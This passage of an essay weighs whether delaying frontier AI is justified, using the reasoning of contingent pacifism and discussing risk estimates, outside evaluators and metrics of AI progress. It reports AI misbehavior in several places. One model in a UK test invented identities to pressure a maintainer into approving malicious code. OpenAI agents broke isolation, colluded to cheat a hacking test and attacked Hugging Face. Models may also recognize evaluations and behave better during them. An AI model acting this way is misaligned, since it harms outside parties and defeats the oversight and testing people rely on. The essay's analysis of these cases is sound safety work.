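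More recent evidence suggests greater concern, though little of it measures the chance of extinction. In May and June 2026, the forecasters in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, who included AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, thought AI was more likely than not to cause a major harm event by 2050, though such an event could fall far short of killing everyone. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of surveyed AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development.

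These sources estimate the size of the risk, but none estimates how much of it a year's wait would remove, which matters most in deciding whether to wait. The table shows what share of the risk a year's wait would have to remove to break even, treating each estimate as the chance that AI kills everyone.

| Estimated risk | Source | Share of the risk a year must remove | Share if deaths caused count ten times |
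|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | LeCun (upper limit) | More than all of it | More than all of it |
| 5% | Grace and colleagues, median | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 16.2% | Grace and colleagues, mean | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| 50% | Harvard audience, middle of the median range | 0.5% | 0.05% |

Anyone who accepts the median estimate and the ten-to-one ratio should favor waiting if a year of work would remove even one two-hundredth of the risk. This low threshold is the argument's greatest strength, but a year's delay could still fail to meet it. Safety researchers could spend the year on methods that fail on more capable systems, or a rival could build the same system in the meantime. Someone who agrees with LeCun would also reject any delay that meant losing 20 million lives.

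### Bostrom's case for speed

The figure of 20 million is an assumption, and Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, thinks the benefits could be far larger. He argues that building superintelligence is like a risky operation for a patient with severe heart disease, not like Russian roulette, because without superintelligence everyone now alive will die anyway, most of them within a few decades.

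His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the chance that it kills everyone is x, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97 percent.

The size of the benefit affects this limit much more than a strong constraint on killing does. If years lost to AI count ten times as much as years gained from it, the limit falls from 97 to 77 percent. If a superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33 percent, or about 5 percent with the ten-to-one ratio. So anyone who accepts the estimate of 1,400 years will find it hard to justify never building superintelligence.

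The model compares building now with never building, which conditional opponents don't propose. Bostrom's later models include the option of delay. In these models, safety work removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year, and waiting is best as long as the yearly fall in risk is worth more than the lives lost in the meantime. The best delay is usually less than ten years. It is longest when safety work makes fairly slow but steady progress, because very fast progress soon lowers the risk enough to build, and very slow progress lowers it too little to justify a long wait.

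One simplification makes these delays too short. To give people an average of 40 years to live, Bostrom assumes that one person in 40 dies each year, which would be about 205 million deaths. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only 62 million a year, and for short delays the actual number of deaths is the better guide. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula gives an optimal delay of about eight months with his assumed death rate and about eleven years with the actual one. The true optimum would be somewhat shorter than eleven years, because people alive today would die at a higher rate as they aged, but it would still be years long.

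Bostrom also expects safety work to go fastest once a highly capable system exists, because researchers can then study the system and use it to help them. He recommends moving quickly until that point and then being ready to pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is close to a conditional position, but it opposes releasing such a system too early rather than building it. His approach depends on the system being safe enough to study, which it would not be if it could escape its developers' control during testing.

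The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation. A company that builds superintelligence would be operating on 8.2 billion patients at once, and they would not all choose the same date. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 0.07 percent chance of dying in the next year, so waiting a year is worthwhile for that person if it lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.07 percentage points. For someone with a 10 percent chance of dying within the year, it would have to lower the risk by almost 10 points. Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict here. He argues that policies that prioritize the worst off should favor speed, since the old and the sick have less to lose and are more likely to die waiting. That is a serious reply, but it means that the young and healthy would run a risk for the sake of others, which premise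 2 is supposed to restrict.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* as an argument for rushing, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's claim is narrower, because he considers only the interests of people alive today. In the comments on the version he posted online, Bostrom says he would not defend that perspective as the correct one or the one he holds overall.

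### What would the benefits have to be?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) asks how large a one-time risk of extinction a society should accept in return for AI that raises economic growth from 2 percent a year to 10 percent. The answer depends on how quickly extra income stops making people better off.

| When income doubles, well-being rises by | Highest acceptable risk, growth only | Highest acceptable risk if AI also halves the death rate |
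|---|---|---|
| About as much as it did the last time | 35% | 57% |
| Half as much as the last time | 4.9% | 29% |
| A quarter as much as the last time | 1.9% | 26.5% |

The limits in the bottom two rows barely depend on how rich AI makes people. Even if AI delivered infinite consumption at once, those in the middle column would rise only to 7.1 and 2.6 percent, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more money and could lose their lives. Longer lives would raise the limits more, because they are the same kind of good as the lives that AI puts at risk.

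For premise 3, this means most of the case for taking the risk comes from medicine. The median estimate of 5 percent in the survey of AI researchers is slightly too high to accept for growth alone, unless well-being keeps rising about as much with each doubling of income. If AI halves the death rate, 5 percent is easily low enough to accept. An opponent who gives more weight to deaths caused than to deaths prevented would accept less risk in every case, but would still have to say how much medical progress to expect.

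The models are better at showing what matters than at setting a limit. In a simpler version, Jones uses two figures for the yearly risk of extinction from using AI, both of which he says he made up. If the risk is 1 percent a year, someone in the top row should use AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction overall. If it is 2 percent, the same person should shut AI down immediately.

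As Jones points out, these models also leave out the possibility of making AI safer before using it. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds a pause for safety work and some economic growth without advanced AI, and finds that both weaken the case for accepting a high risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person. In most of the scenarios he considers, that would justify spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI. Spending that much could make a year of waiting more productive, or make waiting unnecessary.

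### If future generations count

The calculation so far counts only people alive today, but extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from existing. If we count 100 billion future people, a one-year delay would break even if it lowered the risk by about 0.018 percentage points, rather than 0.24. With a trillion, the break-even reduction would be 0.002 percentage points. The ten-to-one ratio should not apply to future people, since failing to bring someone into existence is not killing them, but with numbers this large, whether it applies hardly matters.

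This view makes longer delays easy to justify, perhaps too easy. If enough people might live in the future, almost any reduction in risk would be worth almost any sacrifice today. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, argue that democratic governments cannot base policy on this reasoning, because it would require extreme sacrifices from their citizens. They also think governments do not need it, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes. An opponent of AI could likewise treat future generations as an additional reason to wait, without making the argument depend on them.

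Giving weight to future generations can also favor building AI, but this depends on the choice being between building it now and never building it. When Jones gives more weight to the future and assumes that AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent, because everyone born later would live longer too. If the choice is instead between building AI now and building it next year, only the people who die during the wait would miss out on longer lives.

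Waiting does carry one risk for future generations. Humanity could destroy itself first in some other way, such as with engineered diseases, when a well-behaved superintelligence might have prevented it. A delay would be justified only if each year of waiting reduced the risk from AI by more than that year's risk of other catastrophes that AI could have prevented.

### Could narrower AI do the same good?

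The constraint on killing, as McMahan states it, also requires the killing to be necessary. If specialized medical AI could save the same lives as a superintelligence with far less danger, the superintelligence's greater risk would be unnecessary. Most of the benefits that Bostrom and Jones count would then no longer be a reason to build it.

Even if narrower tools could prevent only 15 million of the 20 million deaths in the example, delaying superintelligence by a year would lead to 5 million deaths instead of 20 million, and the break-even point would fall from 0.24 to about 0.06 percentage points. Bostrom accepts that effective treatments for aging, whether or not specialized AI produced them, could justify waiting much longer. If we became confident that such treatments would cut age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence.

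He does not expect this to happen soon, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then have to reach billions of people. That is true, but trials would also slow a superintelligence's treatments. The better argument for general systems is that biology may require the kind of broad reasoning that makes a system dangerous. Jones mentions that AI already helps with protein folding, drug discovery and reading medical images, which shows that narrower tools are useful but not that they could halve the death rate. Neither side has a good estimate of how much of the benefit narrower tools could provide.

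### What would defeat each premise?

Premise 1 would fail if researchers showed that frontier systems could not realistically cause mass death, or if nearly everyone at risk agreed to the risk, which is unlikely. It would be easier to show that building now improves the survival chances of almost everyone, including the young and healthy. That finding would leave Premise 1 true, but most people would have little reason to complain about the risk.

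Premise 2 is a moral claim, so no experiment could refute it. It would fail if McMahan is right that the required benefit rises in proportion to the risk, because a constraint strong enough to demand a much greater good would then also forbid ordinary driving. It would also be much weaker if deaths caused by an AI system counted no more than deaths from disease. The good would then only have to be greater, not much greater, and opponents would have to show that waiting a year lowers the risk by 0.24 percentage points rather than 0.024.

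Premise 3 would fail if waiting achieved too little. The clearest evidence of that would be a year of well-funded safety work that didn't reduce the risk, or strong grounds for putting the whole risk below 0.024 percent. The premise could also fail if general systems began to produce treatments that greatly lowered death rates and specialized tools could not match them. For now, the evidence supports premise 3 for someone who accepts the median estimate of the risk, thinks a year of safety work would remove at least a twentieth of it, and expects superintelligence to save about 20 million lives a year. Someone who expects superintelligence to save 60 million lives a year, about the number of people who now die each year, would have to think safety work would remove three times as much of the risk.

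## The argument from unreliable judgements of safety

The argument from disproportionate risk requires an estimate of how dangerous AI is, and experts' estimates differ enormously. Bazargan's epistemic version of contingent pacifism seems to avoid this problem because it depends on whether we can trust the people who decide that a war is just or, in the case of AI, that a system is safe.

### Governments that misjudge wars

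Bazargan's presumption against war rests on how often governments mistake unjust wars for just ones, and on how much harm unjust wars do. A government's claim to have a just cause should therefore not convince anyone by itself. The presumption is strongest when a government was at fault for recent mistakes and refuses to guard against repeating them, and much weaker when it has made no recent mistakes.

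The presumption no longer holds when people can confirm the facts without relying on the government. Suppose a government announces that a neighboring country has begun a genocide. Its past mistakes are a reason to doubt that the genocide is happening, especially if the government has invented one before, but not to doubt that stopping a genocide is a just cause. If foreign journalists and aid workers report the same massacres, the government's past lies matter much less.

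Bazargan accepts that this policy would prevent some just wars. A government that can't reliably tell just wars from unjust ones has to choose between fighting both kinds and fighting almost none, and Bazargan thinks that fighting both does more harm. Even if fighting both did somewhat less harm, Bazargan would keep the presumption, because causing deaths is worse than allowing them.

This defense is missing a premise. Bazargan claims that the presumption blocks a just war only when we have strong reasons to believe that the war is unjust. But a government's bad record shows only that its word is poor evidence. That leaves us without a good reason to think the war is just, but it doesn't give us a good reason to think it is unjust. So the argument must also assume that nobody should start a war without good reason to believe it is just. Most people would accept that assumption about war,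 but many developers reject the equivalent for AI, which is that it shouldn't be built until it has been shown to be safe.

### The same argument about developers

Restated for AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. Developers too often judge unsafe systems to be safe.
2. An unsafe frontier system could do enormous harm.
3. So a developer's own judgement that a system is safe is not a good enough reason to build or release it.
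4. So there should be a presumption against building or releasing frontier systems, and a stronger one for developers with a worse record.
5. The presumption gives way when people who do not depend on the developer can confirm that a system is safe.

Readers will grant premise 2 unless their estimate of catastrophe is among the lowest. Premise 1 is harder to assess, because whether mistakes happen "too often" depends on more than the developer's skill.

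Suppose 10 percent of the systems a developer considers are unsafe, and the developer clears 95 percent of the safe ones and 30 percent of the unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 systems, it will clear 855 safe ones and 30 unsafe ones, so about 3.4 percent of the systems it clears are unsafe. The table shows how this share changes if the developer is a worse judge, or if more of the systems it considers are unsafe.

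| Share of unsafe systems that the developer clears | Unsafe share of cleared systems, if 10% of candidates are unsafe | Unsafe share of cleared systems, if 50% are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.4% | 24% |
| 60% | 6.6% | 39% |

Making the developer twice as likely to miss an unsafe system roughly doubles the share of approved systems that are unsafe, but raising the proportion of unsafe candidates from 10 to 50 percent multiplies that share by about seven. A developer with the same staff and tests could therefore become much less trustworthy because its newer systems are harder to make safe. The argument also still depends on an estimate of danger, since it requires a rough estimate of how many candidate systems are unsafe.

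Whether 3.4 percent is too high depends on how the harm from an unsafe system compares with the good from a safe one. Refusing all 1,000 systems would prevent 30 mistaken clearances but give up 855 safe systems. That is worthwhile if an unsafe system does more than 28.5 times as much harm as a safe one does good, or 2.85 times if harm caused counts ten times as much as benefits forgone. A chatbot with an annoying fault would do far less harm than that. A system that killed millions of people would probably exceed the threshold, unless the safe systems saved lives on a similar scale. The argument is therefore strongest against the most capable systems, and for ordinary models it supports little more than careful testing.

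### The record since 2025

Bazargan gives no count of mistaken wars, and nobody has a proper count of the AI systems that developers mistakenly cleared as safe. A developer discovers such a mistake only when a system visibly fails, and outsiders seldom hear about the systems that a developer rejected.

The clearest reversal, though a minor one, came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI, some of its testers had felt that something was slightly off, but it released the update because the standard tests and a trial with users looked good.

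Mistakes can also happen before release, as when OpenAI ran the agents that went on to attack the AI company Hugging Face. Clearing a system as safe also means assuming that its safeguards are running, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case in which they were not. In 2026, outside testers found gaps in the system one company used to monitor its own AI agents.

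We can learn more from the reasons developers give for their judgements. Anthropic argues in its published risk reports that the danger from its models is low, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, has reviewed several of these reports using unpublished evidence. METR (2025) first reviewed a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and its questions led to several revisions. In March 2026, METR (2026) found the evidence in a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 mostly clear. Two months later, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was "very low". Most recently, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's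 early warning threshold.

Anthropic was also more confident in public than in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it hid how close the estimate was to two.

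Anthropic published criticisms from its own model, Claude, and called them fair. According to The Next Web, Claude wrote that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports", that a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly, and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. A model that has trained on a test can pass it without being safe.

Most of these errors made the company's systems look safer than the evidence justified. We would expect this from a company with models to sell, but it may also be because reviewers look harder for unjustified reassurance than for unjustified alarm. However, METR's latest review supports Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk was low. Developers have also been the first to catch some problems. For example, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own alignment tests, and Anthropic decided to raise its stated risk level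 even though senior staff disagreed about it.

This is decent evidence that developers overstate how much they know, but much weaker evidence that they often judge dangerous systems to be safe, which is the claim premise 1 depends on.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Suppose an outside evaluator, with the same error rates as the developer in the example, also has to clear every system. If the two make mistakes independently, the unsafe share of cleared systems falls from 3.4 percent to 1.1 percent, but together they reject nearly 10 percent of safe systems instead of 5 percent. If the evaluator makes exactly the same mistakes as the developer, perhaps because it sees only what the developer chooses to show, the unsafe share stays at 3.4 percent. An outside evaluator therefore helps only if it has good access and is truly independent.

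Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons this is not enough. A company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. And a model may notice that it is being tested and behave better.

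In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed in September 2026 that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to doing so at once. The next month it brought in six METR employees and gave them company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require redactions, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that it cannot veto the evaluators' conclusions.

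White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of Altman's promise, since each gets only what its task requires. METR, for example, will look for misbehavior in a single large training run.

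Apollo's assignment is close to what premise 5 requires. Over four months, a team of six will check whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether hard tests can provoke such behavior, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

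The first major result came from Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and holding around fifteen interviews. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

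Deeper access seems to have come with heavier redaction. In an earlier pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from some noted exceptions, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. In the November report, METR confirmed a fact about Anthropic that the public could not check. The public therefore has to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement only if METR is more independent than Anthropic.

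### Conflicts of interest

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic and too small, and that it is powerless because Anthropic can withdraw its authority at any time. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who generally could not audit people they had lived with or dated.

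Anthropic didn't pay METR for the November assessment, but it gave METR free access to its models. METR also uses free access to other companies' models for its own research. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company. This rules out the most obvious conflict of interest, but evaluators may still have friends at the company or hope to work there.

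Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, expects jobs to be the main problem with embedded evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level positions at around $400,000 a year. Karpf argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic staff they work beside will eventually apply to join them, and that if evaluators earn the same, the money will come from funders who are deeply invested in Anthropic. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the law requires it. Without such a requirement, Karpf thinks the better comparison is with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed amid fraud.

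Karpf objects more broadly to letting developers set the pace at all. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but points out that Anthropic is leading the race, is preparing to sell shares to the public, and wants governments to require the testing it already does. Every part of the plan would help the company, and Karpf expects Anthropic to drop any part that gets in its way.

The natural reply is that developers know most about their own systems. Anthropic says it hopes to close the gap between evaluators' understanding and its own, thereby admitting that one exists. Outsiders have also been wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected AI R&D to accelerate so much, even though people inside the companies had been warning that it would.

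This is a good reason to get evidence from developers, but not to give them the final decision. Governments also usually know more than their citizens about foreign threats, and Bazargan's argument still applies to them because private knowledge makes a false claim harder to expose. The reply works better against Karpf's prediction that companies will capture their evaluators. METR published an unwelcome finding about Anthropic's warning threshold within weeks of starting work inside the company. But capture takes time, and a single report is weak evidence of what evaluators will write after several years there.

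### Government testers

If companies can capture the evaluators they invite, government testers look like a better source of confirmation. The UK's AI Security Institute has usually tested new models before release. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic left the institute out for the first time in September 2026. In *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, Ruberry (2026) describes fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier AI in future.

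Later that month, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quotes a senior official as saying that this was the policy for every new frontier model because "they're American companies". American testing may still provide independent confirmation, but Ruberry also reports concern about how little the administration has disclosed about its AI security framework. A British opponent of AI has little reason to accept a clearance based on tests that nobody in Britain can examine.

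Government testers also make mistakes. In July 2026 the UK institute noticed data leaving one of its test systems through an anonymity network. It reviewed 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge and found ten in which an AI agent had acted against real people or organizations without permission, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). In one run, Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented identities to try to pressure a software maintainer into approving malicious code, but failed. The institute found no evidence of real harm, but it accepted part of the blame because it had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters.

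This should not surprise contingent pacifists, whose argument starts from governments' misjudgements. Giving the decision to a government removes the developer's commercial interest, but the government's judgement then needs checking too.

### Does a clean record carry over?

A developer might answer premise 1 by pointing out that none of its releases has caused a catastrophe. Even if future systems resembled past ones, this record would not rule out a serious risk. If every release had a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, there would still be about a 55 percent chance of getting through thirty releases without one.

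Future systems may also not resemble past ones. Amodei writes that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying alignment in the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. If he is right, the safe release of those models is almost no evidence that today's models are safe, and we may learn little from today's models about the safety of a superintelligence.

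Better behavior in tests is also ambiguous evidence of safety. Newer models did better than Mythos 5 in the UK institute's tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this reflects improved training or awareness of being evaluated. If unsafe models recognize tests and pass them as often as safe models do, a pass is no evidence of safety.

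Opponents face a version of the same problem, since misbehavior by a weak system is also little evidence of how a strong one will behave. But when the record is of someone's judgements of safety, a bad record predicts performance on harder cases better than a good one does. An inspector who misses cracks in footbridges will probably miss them in suspension bridges, but one who finds them in footbridges may still fail at the harder job. A developer that has made a mistake can weaken this inference by changing how it makes decisions, which is why Bazargan treats governments that refuse to do so more severely.

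### Does one company's error count against another?

Bazargan ties the presumption to particular governments, so a careful AI company could object to being held back by a rival's mistakes. Amodei rejects this defense for Anthropic. He thinks every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, because similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry. The UK tests partly support him. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions the institute recorded, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

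It seems reasonable to look at what caused the error. If a model deceived its testers because nobody yet knows how to train that behavior away, the failure counts against every company that uses similar methods, but if a company left its filters off, it counts mainly against that company. Treating every error as the whole industry's would also remove an incentive to be careful, since no company could earn a weaker presumption by being more careful than its rivals.

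A presumption based on track records also penalizes companies for candor. Much of the evidence against Anthropic is available only because the company gave evaluators access and published criticisms of its own reports. A company that had disclosed nothing would appear to have a cleaner record. To avoid rewarding secrecy, an opponent should treat such a company's record as unknown and presume against its systems at least as strongly as against those of a company that has disclosed a few mistakes.

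## Findings that should trigger opposition

Anyone who would let developers continue until there is evidence of danger has to decide what would count as evidence. People who already oppose building frontier AI also have to decide which findings should make their opposition wider or stricter.

### What makes a good trigger

A good trigger is evidence for a premise of the argument for opposition. A model passing a law exam shows that AI has become more capable, but not that AI's risks outweigh its benefits or that the model's developer is a poor judge of safety.

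The trigger also needs to be observable before the harm it warns of occurs. If someone used a chatbot to engineer an epidemic, the danger would become obvious only after people had caught the disease.

Developers and opponents should agree in advance on which findings should trigger opposition, while neither side knows whom the results will favor. Once a result is in, opponents are tempted to call it alarming regardless of what it shows, and developers to decide that it falls just short of worrying.

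A trigger should be hard to game. If it applied only to released models, a company could avoid it by keeping its best model for internal use. Opponents can also game a trigger, for instance by running a thousand tests and publicizing only the worst result.

Finally, someone has to commit in advance to act when the trigger occurs, because otherwise people may worry without doing anything. Some developers have made such commitments about thresholds they set themselves.

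Few findings do well on all five counts, partly because early evidence is usually weak. Scores on a programming test rise long before any harm, but they are poor evidence that harm will follow. A break-in by AI systems is much better evidence, but by then some harm has already happened.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Recursive self-improvement matters to both arguments for opposition. Suppose a gain in capability that used to take a year now takes six months. Safety researchers working at their old speed will get half as much done before the more capable system arrives. The developer will also have less experience with each system before it builds the next, so its record of safe releases will be a poorer guide. But if AI also doubles the speed of safety research, safety researchers will get as much done as before. A good trigger would therefore be capabilities advancing faster than safety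 work, not just faster than before.

Company leaders say that recursive self-improvement has begun. Amodei writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He thinks companies should pursue this "very carefully, if at all". The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warns about automated AI research. Altman went further on a podcast in July, saying "We are now, like, in the singularity" (ARY News, *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare*, 2026). The term refers to the moment when technology surpasses human intelligence and control.

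These people know their own systems well, but they also have investors to impress, so outside measurements matter. The best known is METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes skilled people when a model has a 50 percent chance of completing it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, and the time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model can run, since models usually finish several times faster than people.

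The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks. They found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

METR needed new tasks because its old ones could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Testing people on long tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives the example of 50 tasks of 32 hours each. Having two people attempt each one would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of the human times in the new set are therefore estimates.

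The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. The time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured 27 hours could be anything from 12 to 62. At the current rate, a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress, so a trigger set at 40 hours might go off four months early or late, which is tolerable if people plan for it.

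However, multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Some of the early growth in time horizons was therefore easier to achieve than it looked. This gives little reason to discount recent growth, because models passed that range long ago, and beyond it difficulty rises steadily with each multiple of human time.

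A larger problem is that METR's main tasks have answers that a computer can check, which much research lacks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy and developers can train models on the results. METR's November update therefore included a few tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design tests that METR could use in its own work, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving, and METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, when models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

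*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's figures with data on the work employees at OpenAI and Google give their models. At an 80 percent success rate, these models could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's tasks were 33 and 41 times as long. If time horizons on real work also double every 3.6 months, they are about a year and a half behind those on METR's tasks. Naam expects a longer lag, because OpenAI's figures for real work rose much more slowly than METR's trend between June and October. Some of the tasks employees assign may be impossible, which would exaggerate the gap, but this is unlikely to explain a factor of 33.

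Time horizons are a poor trigger on their own. They are public and rise well before any harm, but nobody knows which time horizon would mean that AI can run a research program.

Measuring the speed of research directly would be better. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which researchers had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. That is a speed-up of 1.8 times between models a few months apart, but the experiment covered only one task, which had a clear measure of success.

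METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed is closer to what a trigger needs. METR thought AI had probably caused most of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz highlights that METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

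If the two sides had agreed beforehand that a doubling in the rate of progress would be a trigger, they could still have disagreed about whether it had occurred, because METR's plausible range ran from 1.3 to 3 times. Each side could have relied on the end of the range that favored its default position. A numerical trigger therefore has to specify whether the low end, the middle or the high end of the range counts.

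If capabilities did outpace safety work, that would justify opposing the practice of letting AI do research on its successors with little human control. Opposing only the release of new models would achieve little, because companies use their best models internally first. Opposing all frontier work would go too far unless companies could no longer build frontier models without automated research. They may be getting close to that point, since AI already writes most of their code. For now, the evidence that capabilities are accelerating is good, but METR did not measure whether safety research at Anthropic had sped up as much. Someone who requires proof of danger before opposing automated research could reasonably wait for that comparison, but anyone who wants it proven safe first should already favor limits.

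### Harmful behavior that nobody asked for

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found.

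OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. The instructions ruled out any other method. But the test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the practice programs cannot be broken into this way, which made the task impossible for many of the agents.

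OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat. Around 700 then joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. They gained access to private code and database records. The agents recognized in their reasoning that this was unethical and outside their task, but took part anyway. Some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others.

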